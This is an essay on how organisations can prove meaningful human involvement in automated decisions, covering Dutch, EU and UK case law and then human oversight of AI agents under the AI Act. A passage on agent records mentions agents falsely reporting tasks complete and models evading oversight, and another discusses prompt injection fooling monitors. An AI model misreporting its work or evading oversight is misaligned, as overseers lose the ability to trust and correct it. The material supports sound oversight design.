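A Dutch case shows how a regulator reacts when an organisation cannot say whether people were involved. The Dutch tax authority uses more than 100 automated instruments to select cases for closer attention. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) had advised that such selection could be lawful without special legislation if it met certain conditions, including meaningful human intervention. In March 2025 the regulator asked the tax authority how its instruments worked.

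The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens responded to the tax authority's answers that August with a letter requesting a plan, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025). For more than half of the instruments, the selection criteria rested on general experience or had no documented basis. In some cases there was no human intervention, or the tax authority did not know whether there was any. The regulator noted that human intervention is not always required before a decision, for instance when it has no significant effect on the person. It still had serious doubts about compliance and urged the tax authority to produce a plan for testing its instruments by 1 December 2025.

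According to an internal finance ministry note, *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025), the regulator could not establish from the available information whether the tax authority complied with Article 22. Meaningful intervention was not always present, or the tax authority had not yet been able to demonstrate it.

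The regulator treated the missing evidence as something the tax authority had to fix, as one would expect under the accountability duty, but not as proof of a violation, and it imposed no fine in the letter. Its request was about instruments, and it did not ask the tax authority to reconstruct who had reviewed each taxpayer's case.

### The Uber and Ola cases

Courts in Amsterdam have considered whether describing a review process proves that people reviewed particular decisions. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola sued for information about how the companies used software in decisions about them. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts after accusing them of fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber called these deactivations final. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions without meaningful human intervention.

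Uber answered that its software flagged signs of fraud, a specialist team investigated them under internal protocols, and two employees had to agree before an account was permanently deactivated. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this and held that the deactivations were not solely automated. A general description of the process was enough at first instance, largely because the drivers had little to contradict it with.

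The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion on 4 April 2023. It was not satisfied that the employees had played more than a symbolic part in these deactivations. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and there had been no personal contact with the drivers. WageIndicator's summary of the case, *April 2023*, also mentions the lack of contact. The court treated the deactivations as automated decisions, which entitled the drivers to information about the logic behind them.

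The two rulings differ mainly in what the courts expected Uber to show. The district court asked whether Uber had a process involving people and found its answer credible. The Court of Appeal asked what those people had contributed in these cases. It didn't prescribe a form of record, and evidence of the reviewers' competence would have helped Uber, even though that is evidence about the organisation. But a rule that two employees must agree does not show that either of them examined the driver's trips, just as the bank's override button does not show that its analyst read an application.

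The Ola dispute is less informative about proof of human involvement. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), the district court in the 2021 case ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court had recognised such a right. The appeal concerned a fraud probability score, an earnings profile and the allocation of rides. WageIndicator lists the legal questions as whether such processing affected drivers significantly and whether Ola could rely on an exception, so the case did not centre on a description of human review. The Court of Appeal found that several of these processes were automated decisions.

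The companies could not avoid explaining these decisions by citing trade secrets, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply.

### The 2026 fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions about drivers and had not told them enough about this. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed, and there is no final judgment.

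Uber's system temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some temporarily and some permanently. CNIL, France's data protection regulator, cooperated in the case. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

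Uber disputes part of this, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says its policies include human reviews and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also argued that the fine was disproportionate, saying that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

If a person reviewed all 126 deactivations, 126 short records could show who did so, when, and what they considered. A policy that provides for human review cannot show this, because the dispute is over whether Uber followed one. The authority evidently did not accept that people had made these decisions. *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026), an article by the compliance company Kaamel, reports that the authority announced the fine without publishing the full decision. It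 is therefore unclear whether Uber had records of human review and, if it did, whether the authority examined and rejected them.

In 2024 the EU adopted a stricter rule for platform workers, such as drivers and couriers who find work through an app. Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Under the GDPR, a platform can concede that software made the decision and rely on an exception. The directive removes that option for these decisions, so a platform will have to defend each disputed suspension as a human decision. The platform must also give reasons and, in principle, answer a worker's request for review within two weeks.

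Having a person review every decision becomes much harder as the number of decisions grows. In a collective claim filed in the Netherlands, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation argues that Uber also violates Article 22 when its software sets the pay for each ride and chooses which driver gets it. No court has ruled on the claim. If it succeeds, Uber could hardly have a person review every ride, so it would probably need to rely on an exception or change how the system works.

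### Credit scores before the Court of Justice

The Court of Justice, whose rulings bind courts throughout the EU, has decided two cases on credit scoring. Both involved one company that calculates scores and another that uses them. Under this arrangement, each company can easily say that the other made the decision.

In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (case C-634/21, decided December 2023), a lender refused a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA outlined how its scoring worked but withheld the details as trade secrets, and argued that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

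Neither company submitted a file on human review, so the Court did not have to decide whether such a file would be proof. But to establish what determined the outcome, it looked at how lenders used the scores in practice rather than accept the formal division of roles, in which the agency advises and the lender decides.

This makes a very low override rate a legal risk for a lender, because it suggests that the score decides. The lender would naturally rebut this in a particular case with a record showing that the analyst considered something beyond the score, such as a job that started after the credit data were collected. The ruling does not define "strong" reliance, so how it applies to lenders who depart from the score in, say, one case in ten is open to argument.

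The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. It could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome. If the company claims that its trade secrets are at risk, it must give the protected information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

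Human involvement was not in dispute, so the case does not address how to prove it. The case does limit the usefulness of general descriptions, because a leaflet on how the company assesses credit cannot show the applicant what was actually applied to her. The Dutch authority's 2026 draft guidelines similarly distinguish a general explanation of a decision-making process from a specific explanation of one decision, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*.

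Together, the two rulings leave the bank with little to gain from being vague about whether the score or the analyst decided to refuse the loan. If the bank says the score was decisive, it must explain how the score came about. If it says the analyst was decisive, it would need to know what she did, because explaining only the score would be incomplete.

### Changes in Britain and proposals in Brussels

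Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covered automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data to evaluate or predict things about them. The ICO explains that profiling is often so complex that a reviewer struggles to explain or challenge its results.

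Parliament has put the regulators' idea of meaningful involvement into the statute, but has loosened the restrictions on decisions made without it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The strictest limits now apply to decisions that use special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin. For most other significant decisions, organisations can rely on software alone, provided they tell people about it and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

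A British bank that cannot prove its analyst was involved will therefore often still have made a lawful decision, if it offered these safeguards. The problem arises when it treated the refusal as a human decision and offered none. The ICO found signs of this among employers. Many described their recruitment tools as support for human decisions, but there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. An organisation that misjudges how its staff use a tool may not realise that it owes candidates these safeguards.

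The European Commission proposed a similar loosening in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, separately from the amendment that delayed the AI Act. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) explains that the proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and would make clear that an organisation may let software decide even where a person could have done so. The text was still unsettled in August 2026, so the existing Article 22 continues to apply.

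If the EU adopts the change, lenders will find it easier to argue that an automated refusal is necessary for entering into a contract. They would then have less reason to claim that an analyst took part, and less need to prove it. An applicant might be better off being told that software refused her, with a right to have a person review the decision, than having a nominal reviewer whose involvement takes the refusal outside Article 22.

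### Payments and the limits of a log

Payment law has dealt with this problem of proof for much longer. Suppose a customer finds that €900 has left her account and says she never approved the payment. Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, requires the payment service provider, usually her bank, to prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and entered in the accounts, and that no technical fault affected it.

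Even that may not be enough. Under the same article, the recorded use of a payment instrument "shall in itself not necessarily be sufficient" to prove that the customer authorised the payment, or that she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank must provide supporting evidence of fraud or gross negligence. Because of the word "necessarily", a court may still find the record convincing in a particular case. But the record doesn't automatically settle the matter, because a thief with the customer's card and code would have left the same log entry.

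The directive also strengthens the record made at the moment of approval. For most online payments, the customer must identify herself with at least two independent elements, such as a password and her phone. Her approval is tied to an exact amount and payee, both of which she must be able to see, and it becomes invalid if either changes. The bank's record can therefore show that a customer who approved €90 for a bookshop did not approve €900 for a stranger. Some low-risk and small payments are exempt.

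Several of these ideas apply well to decisions made with AI. An approval is stronger evidence when it is tied to exactly what was approved. For a loan refusal, that would be the application, the score and the proposed outcome as the analyst saw them. If the software later recalculated the score, her approval would not cover the new result. It seems right that the organisation should carry the burden of proof, since it chose the system and holds the records. A court should treat a log entry reading "reviewed" as evidence to weigh, since the analyst could have clicked without reading, or a colleague could have used her account.

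The payment and loan cases differ in who can contradict the record. The customer knows whether she approved the payment, and her denial starts the dispute. The loan applicant was not there when the bank processed her application and doesn't know what the analyst did. The analyst knows, but she works for the bank and may not want to admit that she cleared her queue without reading the applications. A false record of review is therefore less likely to be challenged than a false record of payment.

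Payment law also concerns consent, which is easier to establish than judgment. A customer who is tricked into sending money to a fraudster may still have authorised the payment in the legal sense. Similarly, an analyst can approve exactly the refusal shown on her screen without noticing that it is based on somebody else's debts. Tying her approval to the details would prove what she approved, but not whether she had thought about it.

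These rules cover actions that someone has to approve. They offer little guidance for a person who monitors a system and lets it continue, because she may have done nothing that could be authenticated.

### Naming the person or the algorithm

Article 26 of the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation requires investment firms to report their transactions to the authorities by the end of the next working day. For each transaction, the firm must identify the people or computer algorithms within the firm responsible for the investment decision and for carrying out the transaction.

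The technical rules give these two roles separate fields. If a portfolio manager decides to buy shares and software chooses when and where to place the order, the firm names the manager in one field and the algorithm in the other. If several people in the firm make the investment decision together, the firm reports the one with primary responsibility, using criteria set in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient name after a trade has gone wrong. Each algorithm has its own code, which the firm must use consistently, so a supervisor can find all the trades attributed to it.

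A field of this kind would be useful for AI decisions, mainly because it accepts "an algorithm" as an answer. A firm whose software chooses its trades has no need to pretend that a trader approved them. The bank in the loan example has more reason to pretend that a person decided, because Article 22 of the GDPR would then not apply. Recording the decision separately from its execution would also help, because an employee who only releases the refusal letters would not appear as the person who refused the loans.

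The fields also show that the law can require some information about every decision even when software makes a great many of them. This works because each report is short, standardised and machine-readable, and nobody has to explain why they bought the shares. However, trades are unusually well suited to this kind of reporting, since each has a price, a quantity and an instrument with a standard code. Refused loans and rejected job applications have no comparable format, and the people affected often need the reasons that trade reports leave out.

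A name in a report is also limited evidence of oversight. The firm supplies the information, and the field records who was responsible without showing how much that person knew or considered. When the field contains a code for an algorithm, it doesn't identify anyone who was monitoring the algorithm or could have stopped the trade. The report goes to supervisors looking for market abuse, so the person on the losing side of a trade has no general right to see it.

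If banks had to report loan refusals in this way, the accurate entry for the overnight refusal would name the scoring software. If the applicant were allowed to see that entry, she would learn that no analyst had decided her case, but not whether an analyst could have stopped the refusal.

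## What must be shown when an agent takes thousands of actions?

A credit-scoring system produces one score per applicant, so a bank could in principle have an analyst read every score. Reading every action of an AI agent is much harder, because an agent splits a task into many steps and carries them out itself. The AI Act does not define "AI agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as an AI system that plans, uses outside tools such as databases or email, and carries out intermediate steps without asking a person to approve each one. Under this description, an agent also changes things in the outside world and adjusts its plan according to the results.

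Agents meet the Act's general definition of an AI system, but Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. The taxonomy proposed by Nannini and colleagues classifies an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but not a customer service agent that processes refunds, unless that agent also feeds into credit or insurance decisions. Many companies whose agents take thousands of actions a day will therefore have no duty under Article 14 to provide human oversight.

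Suppose the bank replaces its scoring system with a lending agent. For each application, the agent reads the form, asks for missing payslips, fetches a credit report, checks the applicant's income against her bank statements, calculates a score, and writes and sends the letter. If each application takes 25 actions and 800 arrive each day, the agent takes 20,000 actions a day. The agent is high-risk because it evaluates creditworthiness.

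### The Futurium debate

In *Article 14 at runtime*, Henri Sirkkavaara argued that checks before deployment suit a system that reads a document and labels it, but not an agent. He gave the example of an agent that steals data by combining permissions to read, export and delete it. A risk rating for the underlying model would not reveal this danger, so the deployer has to inspect the agent's actions as they happen.

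He therefore wants every consequential action to be permitted, refused or referred to a person, with the reason recorded. Each decision should use a risk estimate that includes its uncertainty. An estimated risk of 0.4 is a better reason to involve a person if the plausible range is 0.15 to 0.85 than if it is 0.35 to 0.45. The log should make tampering evident, and the deployer should keep recalibrating the estimates as the agent's tools and users change.

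Software would make most of these decisions. If it permits 19,800 of the lending agent's daily actions, the bank will have 19,800 recorded decisions, and possibly none of them will mention a person. Such a record shows human authority only if a reader can trace it to whoever set the rule the software applied.

Sirkkavaara reads the law more strictly than its text supports. He writes that Article 14 obliges deployers to enable oversight, although its duties fall on providers. He also writes that aggregate figures cannot satisfy Article 14 at the level of individual actions, though its text contains no such rule. But he accepts that the Act prescribes no technical architecture.

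Remy Wehrung first asks why anyone granted those three permissions together. The same question applies to the agent's design more broadly, including who defined its escalation paths and the failure rate they would accept. It is often easier to start with these questions. If the lending agent never needs to delete anything, the bank can withhold that permission and have one fewer dangerous sequence to watch for.

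But some jobs need all three permissions. A customer who moves to another bank may ask her old bank for a copy of her data and then ask it to delete the data. An agent that handles both requests has to read, export and delete. The reasons for granting those permissions don't show where the agent sent the copy, so they can't show whether it carried out her wishes or leaked her data.

The two men drew opposite lessons from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. Wehrung thought it showed that supervision during operation cannot be enough, because attackers keep finding ways around safeguards. Sirkkavaara answered that injection works by defeating what the designers intended, so people would have to notice it in the agent's actions. Both seem right. An attacker may fool the monitoring software too, but a file written before the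 attack cannot show that it happened.

Wehrung also worried that deployers would end up using supervision software they could not inspect to prove compliance, and Sirkkavaara agreed that such software should be open to inspection. By mid-May 2026 they had agreed that whoever grants the permissions must justify them, and that others can check the justification against evidence from operation. In Sirkkavaara's version, an authority must be able to ask why the organisation delegated its authority and what the agent did with it. The organisation can answer both questions without a person having looked at each action, and he proposed scoring every action but sending only the riskiest to a person.

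### Permission and authority

A rule that permits the lending agent to send letters does not show who at the bank could decide whether a particular letter should go out. Nannini and colleagues distinguish permission from authority. Controls on permission block disallowed actions, while authority means that "the right human exercises informed judgment over consequential actions before execution".

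They argue that an organisation must settle, before each action runs, who has authority over it and how closely that person should oversee it. The person may audit the action later, monitor it, or approve it in advance, depending on the type of action and the circumstances at that moment. Their example is a credit score close to the cut-off, which calls for closer oversight because the outcome is more likely to be wrong. With a cut-off of 520, the lending agent might hold a refusal at 515 for the analyst to review but send one at 300 without her review.

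A person does not have to approve every action. Outside biometric identification, they write, the need for prior approval depends on the risk that remains after other safeguards. If an action is irreversible and leaves an unacceptable risk to someone's rights, reviewing it afterwards is not enough. They count emails to third parties as irreversible, which would include an emailed loan refusal, although the bank can still apologise and grant the loan later.

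Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Nannini and colleagues claim that it imposes this calculation on every action, which goes beyond its wording. A provider could reasonably set one level of oversight for a whole class of actions. Nannini and colleagues also say that no existing enforcement infrastructure meets the requirement as they describe it. If they are right about both the law and the technology, nobody could lawfully sell a high-risk agent under the new rules until the technology improves.

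Their argument for keeping records is more persuasive. They write that without continuous records of how people exercised authority over actions, a provider cannot show that oversight operated during use rather than only existing in the design. This is essentially the evidence reading of Article 14, applied to agents.

The agent's own account of its work cannot supply the missing evidence. In some tests, deployed agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. Training may also lead a model to evade oversight even when its instructions forbid this. The evidence therefore needs to come from something the agent does not control.

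### Judging sequences instead of single steps

The read, export and delete example raises the question of what an overseer should look at. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) answer that each proposed action should be judged together with the sequence of steps that led to it, which they call the agent's path.

In their scheme, software checks every proposed action against the organisation's rules before the agent carries it out. Each rule can take account of which agent is acting, its path so far, the proposed action, and what the organisation's other agents have done. It returns a probability, from 0 to 1, that the action would break that rule. The software then combines the results:

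v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Here π₁ to πₙ are the probabilities that the action breaks each of the n rules, and v is the probability that it breaks at least one, treating the rules as independent. If the probability is 0.1 for each of three rules, v is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27. Depending on v, the software lets the action through, pauses it (for instance, to ask a person) or blocks it and ends the task.

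One of their sample rules scores actions that send data outside the organisation. The score is the sensitivity rating of the most sensitive data the agent has accessed during the task, divided by the maximum rating. If the lending agent has read bank statements rated 8 out of 10, any email it sends outside the bank scores 0.8. If it has read only the branch opening hours, rated 0, the same email scores 0.

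An outsider who sees only the record of that email therefore cannot tell whether a person should have checked it. Evidence about one action has to include the relevant history, and sometimes another agent's history too. In one of their scenarios, an advisory agent that has seen details of a pending deal delegates a task to a trading agent on the other side of an information barrier, though neither agent breaks a rule by itself.

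Kaptein and colleagues also require that the same inputs always produce the same score. An auditor who has those inputs and the version of the rules in force at the time can recalculate the score and check whether the software should have asked a person. Even if nobody looked at her application, the refused applicant could at least find out whether the bank had followed its own rule on referring cases.

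Kaptein and colleagues write that sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 "while defeating its purpose". The reviewer would get more requests than she could consider, and under time pressure she could start approving them without scrutiny. She might approve an action without noticing that an earlier step had already broken a rule. An attacker could also lead the agent to the approval screen through steps that each look innocent. Kaptein and colleagues still think approval is valuable if software selects the cases for review and shows the reviewer the relevant history.

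Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and two of its authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing this kind of system. The scores in Kyvvu's system indicate how serious a concern is, but nobody has yet calibrated them against actual violations, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of a violation. The scheme also depends on control over the agent's environment. A bank that rents an agent from another company may receive only the agent's logs, in which case it could detect violations but not prevent them.

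### How much can people review?

Spending two minutes on each of the lending agent's 20,000 daily actions would take about 667 hours. The bank would need 84 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. A single analyst reviewing them all in one shift would have 1.44 seconds for each.

If software refers only 1% of the actions to her, she has 200 to review, which one person can do in six hours and forty minutes. But the bank now depends on the software to choose the right 200. Suppose 100 of the day's actions are faulty. A random 1% would contain one of them on average. Software that referred 60 would be much better, but the other 40 would still go ahead unreviewed. To show that this arrangement works, the bank needs evidence of what the software misses as well as a record of the 200 reviews.

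A referral may also concern only a small part of an application. An analyst who confirms that a payslip is genuine has reviewed one of 25 steps, and the bank cannot cite her work as proof that a person considered the refusal.

The referrals may not arrive evenly either. If 150 of them come in before lunch, the analyst will have to rush or let the queue grow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. When the queue exceeds that load, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Nannini and colleagues suggest holding only the steps that depend on the action under review, so the agent could continue with other applications while the analyst looks at one. Both measures make careful review more practical, and records of when the bank used them would be decent evidence that it took its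 reviewers' limits seriously.

### Risk tiers and standing authorisations

Organisations can also sort actions by risk and require different evidence for each tier. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) does this for agents that help security teams. Reversible work, such as sorting and summarising alerts, needs no human record. Medium-impact actions, such as drafting a notification to a regulator, need an analyst's countersignature. Actions that are severe or hard to reverse, or that affect customers, need a named person's approval and a recorded justification.

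By these criteria, the lending agent could fetch a credit report by itself, but a refusal would belong in the top tier because it affects a customer. If the bank refuses 300 of the 800 applicants, reviewing those refusals at two minutes each takes ten hours. That is more than one analyst can do in a day, even though the refusals make up only 1.5% of the agent's actions. The bank should decide what share of actions to review based on the risks and then hire enough reviewers, rather than set the tiers to suit the staff it already has.

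*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which covers agents that write software in regulated fields, lists the evidence each tier produces. In the top tier, this includes the reviewer's identity, the time of the review, the decision and the reasons for it, and any changes the reviewer made. In the middle tier, the agent writes and tests code by itself, and a person approves its release. In the bottom tier, machines produce all the evidence, such as test results and confirmation that monitoring found nothing unusual.

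Anyone who asks who oversaw a bottom-tier action will therefore learn, at best, why the organisation put it in that tier, so the sorting is worth checking too. In the cybersecurity design, the main agent chooses the tier and logs its reasons, so the agent helps decide whether anyone oversees it. This is hard to reconcile with Nannini and colleagues' warning that limits on an agent should be outside it. The bank would have better evidence if a fixed rule assigned the tiers and a named person had approved that rule.

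The tiers can also change over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable, on the grounds that people cannot approve each action in long chains. The same kind of refusal might then need approval in March but not in June. If the bank does not keep old versions of its tiers, it cannot show which version applied to a given applicant.

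With a standing authorisation, a person approves a class of actions in advance, within set limits. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that makes routine reorders within established parameters but refers contracts above its threshold to the procurement director, who sees the terms, the supporting evidence and the reason for the referral. The limits can tighten if warning signs accumulate, such as repeated negotiations with new suppliers that nearly reveal confidential information.

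Standing authorisations can connect thousands of actions to a human decision with little effort. For any one action, the organisation has to show who gave the authorisation, when it was valid, what its limits were, and that the action fell within them. This proves that someone with authority allowed actions of that kind, but not that anyone knew about this particular action or could have stopped it.

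Advance approval carries little weight under data protection law when an agent refuses a loan. If a bank's credit director authorised the agent to refuse everyone who scores below 520, each refusal would still count as solely automated under the British regulator's draft guidance.

Limits on single actions can also fail when actions add up. A purchasing agent that may spend up to €10,000 at a time could place ten orders of €9,000 with the same supplier, all within its authorisation. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and named limits on combined actions as one of the two main remaining gaps. Until better methods exist, a record that each action was within its limit is weak evidence that a person authorised the total.

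### What a sample can prove

The bank can also check a random sample of the actions the agent took without review. Suppose the analyst examines 300 of them and finds no fault. If a proportion p of all such actions were faulty, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.01, so she can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below roughly 1%.

That limit is a useful result for ten hours' work, but 1% of 20,000 actions is 200, so her clean sample is compatible with nearly 200 faulty actions a day. She would need about 3,000 clean checks, or 100 hours, to lower the limit to 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that she recognises every fault she sees. If she misses half of them, the true rate could be close to 2%.

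A sample of single actions can easily miss faults that appear only in a sequence, such as the email that would have been harmless if the agent had not read the bank statements first. The bank would do better to sample whole applications, although each would take longer to check. It could also sample refusals more heavily than requests for payslips, since a faulty refusal does more harm.

The applicant still can't tell from a fault rate below 1% whether her own refusal was one of the faults. If her application was in the sample, the record of what the analyst found in it helps her. The sample is good evidence for an inspector who wants to know how the agent performs overall.

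### The draft standard on human oversight

A European standard may eventually give providers more guidance on choosing among these methods. The draft, prEN 18229-3, comes from the joint AI committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. DIN, the German standards body, publishes the draft's contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and sells the full text from €105.20.

The contents list has three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Other headings cover the time available to react, overloaded overseers, tests for automation bias, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. The draft also has clauses on how an overseer can disregard, override or reverse an output or bring the system to a safe state. The categories resemble the retrospective, real-time and continuous oversight that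 Nannini and colleagues describe. Nannini's co-author Enrico Panai may be the link, since StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists him among the experts involved.

The standard is still a draft, so following it creates no presumption of compliance with the Act. According to DIN, the draft came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. Two weeks after that deadline, the European Parliament briefing still listed it as under development.

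Publication may come sooner because CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that certain drafts could skip the final vote after a positive public enquiry, with any comments left for the next version. Nannini and colleagues report that this applies to six of the most delayed drafts. It is unclear whether the oversight draft is one of them, because in January 2026 it was still part of a larger draft that also covered logging and transparency. If it skips the vote, objections from the autumn will not change the first edition.

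Each type of measure needs different evidence that it operated:

| Measure | Evidence that it operated | What this could tell one applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | Which cases a person reviewed, how the bank chose them, what the reviewer found and what the bank corrected | Whether anyone reviewed her refusal, and whether the bank could still reverse it by then |
| Alert-triggered intervention | The alert rule in force, when each alert reached a named person, that person's response, and tests with planted faults | Whether her case set off an alert and, if not, how far it was from the threshold |
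| Continuous monitoring | Who was on duty, what they could see, how many agents they were watching, and drills with the stop control | Whether someone with the power to stop her refusal was watching when it went out |

For retrospective review, corrections are the most convincing evidence. A weekly report that lists the same error five times and leads to no change shows that somebody read the files, but not that the review reduced any risk. Timing also matters, because a reviewer who finds a wrongly refused loan application after three days can probably still arrange the loan, but after three months the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate.

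Alerts are harder to assess because most actions do not trigger one. A month without alerts could mean that the agent behaved well or that the alert rule was broken. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends adding synthetic failures and known bad outputs to the cases that reviewers see and counting how many they catch, which tests the reviewers but not the alert rule. To test the rule as well, the bank would have to plant the faults earlier, among the agent's ordinary actions, and count how many reach a reviewer.

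Continuous monitoring leaves the least evidence, since someone who watches attentively and sees nothing wrong has nothing to write down. A duty roster and a login show that she was there. If the bank also runs a drill, staging a fault at an unannounced time, and she stops the agent within forty seconds, this is good evidence that she could have stopped it during a real fault that day. The evidence would be much weaker if she had been watching three agents during the drill and thirty when the refusal was sent to the applicant.

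The companion draft on logging may not fill these gaps. Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can verify that it operated as the approved version and within its intended purpose. The definition does not mention the people overseeing the system. The contents list includes a heading on the people involved in review only under remote biometric identification. A provider might follow the logging standard closely and still leave the bank with no record of who was watching its lending agent.

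Evidence that a person was watching proves little if no one could intervene in real time. An agent that blocks stolen payment cards, for example, may have to act within a fraction of a second. The organisation can instead show who approved the limits on the agent's actions, that an automatic stop worked when tested, and how quickly a person could undo a mistake. The draft's heading refers to "technical infeasibility", which seems to fit card blocking better than lending. A lending agent may send a refusal letter one second after calculating the score, but nothing technical prevents the bank from holding the letter until its analyst arrives at nine.

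## What must a record contain to show human authority over one action?

To show that a person had authority over an action, a record must link the action to an identified person, the source and limits of their power, and the period when they could still have stopped it. To show that they used this authority, it must also contain what they saw, what they chose, and what the system then did. A plain action log, which lists what the system did and when, contains very little of this.

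### Janssen's criterion

Janssen specifies when a record can answer a question of fact, which he calls a determination. A determination must have legal significance and a yes-or-no answer that depends on particular events, the authority behind them and how they relate to each other. One example is "Could anyone have stopped this refusal?" The question "Does the scoring system treat applicants fairly?" is not a determination, because answering it requires evaluating the system's behaviour as a whole.

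A record is enough to answer a yes-or-no question if a single procedure, using only the record, would give the correct answer in every case the question covers. No such procedure exists if two of those cases could leave identical records but have different answers.

Suppose the bank's log contains two entries that both read "refusal letter sent, permitted by rules". In one case an analyst had the application on her screen and could have held the letter. In the other the office was empty. The entries don't show which letter a person could have stopped.

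Janssen considers determinations of whether an event of type X, in legal category C, stood in relation R to an event of type Y. He argues that to support such a determination, a record must contain a typing, which assigns the recorded events to the legal category. An inspector can't use an entry reading "status 7", for example, until something establishes that status 7 means a refusal of credit to a person. In his view, the record must also contain the relation on which the determination depends, such as that an approval applied to this refusal and not to another one.

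The bank could keep the typing in its letter system and the relations in its duty rosters and permission history, as long as an outsider can link the two.

### Four questions a plain log cannot answer

Janssen applies the criterion to four determinations, each time assuming a log that records only the action, its time and whether the rules permitted it.

An inspector who asks whether protected data left the controlled environment may find a sent message in the log. The inspector also needs to know whether the message's contents belonged to a protected category and whether its recipient was outside the organisation.

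It is harder to show whether an information barrier held. When one agent reads confidential documents about a company takeover and another messages a trading desk, each within its permissions, the barrier has failed only if information from the documents reached the message. The record therefore has to trace where the contents of the message came from.

The other two questions are about human authority. The answer to "Was a human able to intervene?" depends on whether the analyst had authority and a usable intervention window, and the time the letter left establishes neither. To assess the window, an inspector needs to know when the refusal became visible to the analyst (a), when the letter left (b), and how long she needed to read the application and stop the letter (d). The window was usable only if b − a ≥ d.

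Suppose the analyst starts at nine, the letters leave at noon, and 90 refusals are waiting. If each takes three minutes, she can read 60, and the other 30 letters will leave unread. She could have stopped any one of those 30 by reading it earlier, so a record of a single refusal would make her oversight look better than it was unless it included the length of the queue.

Whether she was "able to intervene" in one of those 30 cases is partly a matter of judgment, though Janssen treats it as a yes-or-no question of fact. Deciding whether a window was usable means deciding how much time and skill a reviewer needs. A record can show the minutes available and the queue length, but a court or regulator would still have to decide whether the reviewer had enough time.

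"Was delegated authority valid when used?" is closer to a pure question of fact. Someone must have granted the authority before the action, no one can have revoked it by then, and it must have covered the action. Suppose the bank's credit director lets the analyst reverse refusals of up to €10,000, then withdraws that power at 10:30 one day. At 10:40 the analyst reverses a refusal, and the log records the reversal under her name. If the bank keeps only a table of current permissions, an inspector who checks it a month later can't tell whether the analyst still had the power at 10:40. The inspector needs a history that shows when each permission started and ended.

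The inspector may also have to follow the authority upwards, since the credit director cannot delegate a power that the director does not have.

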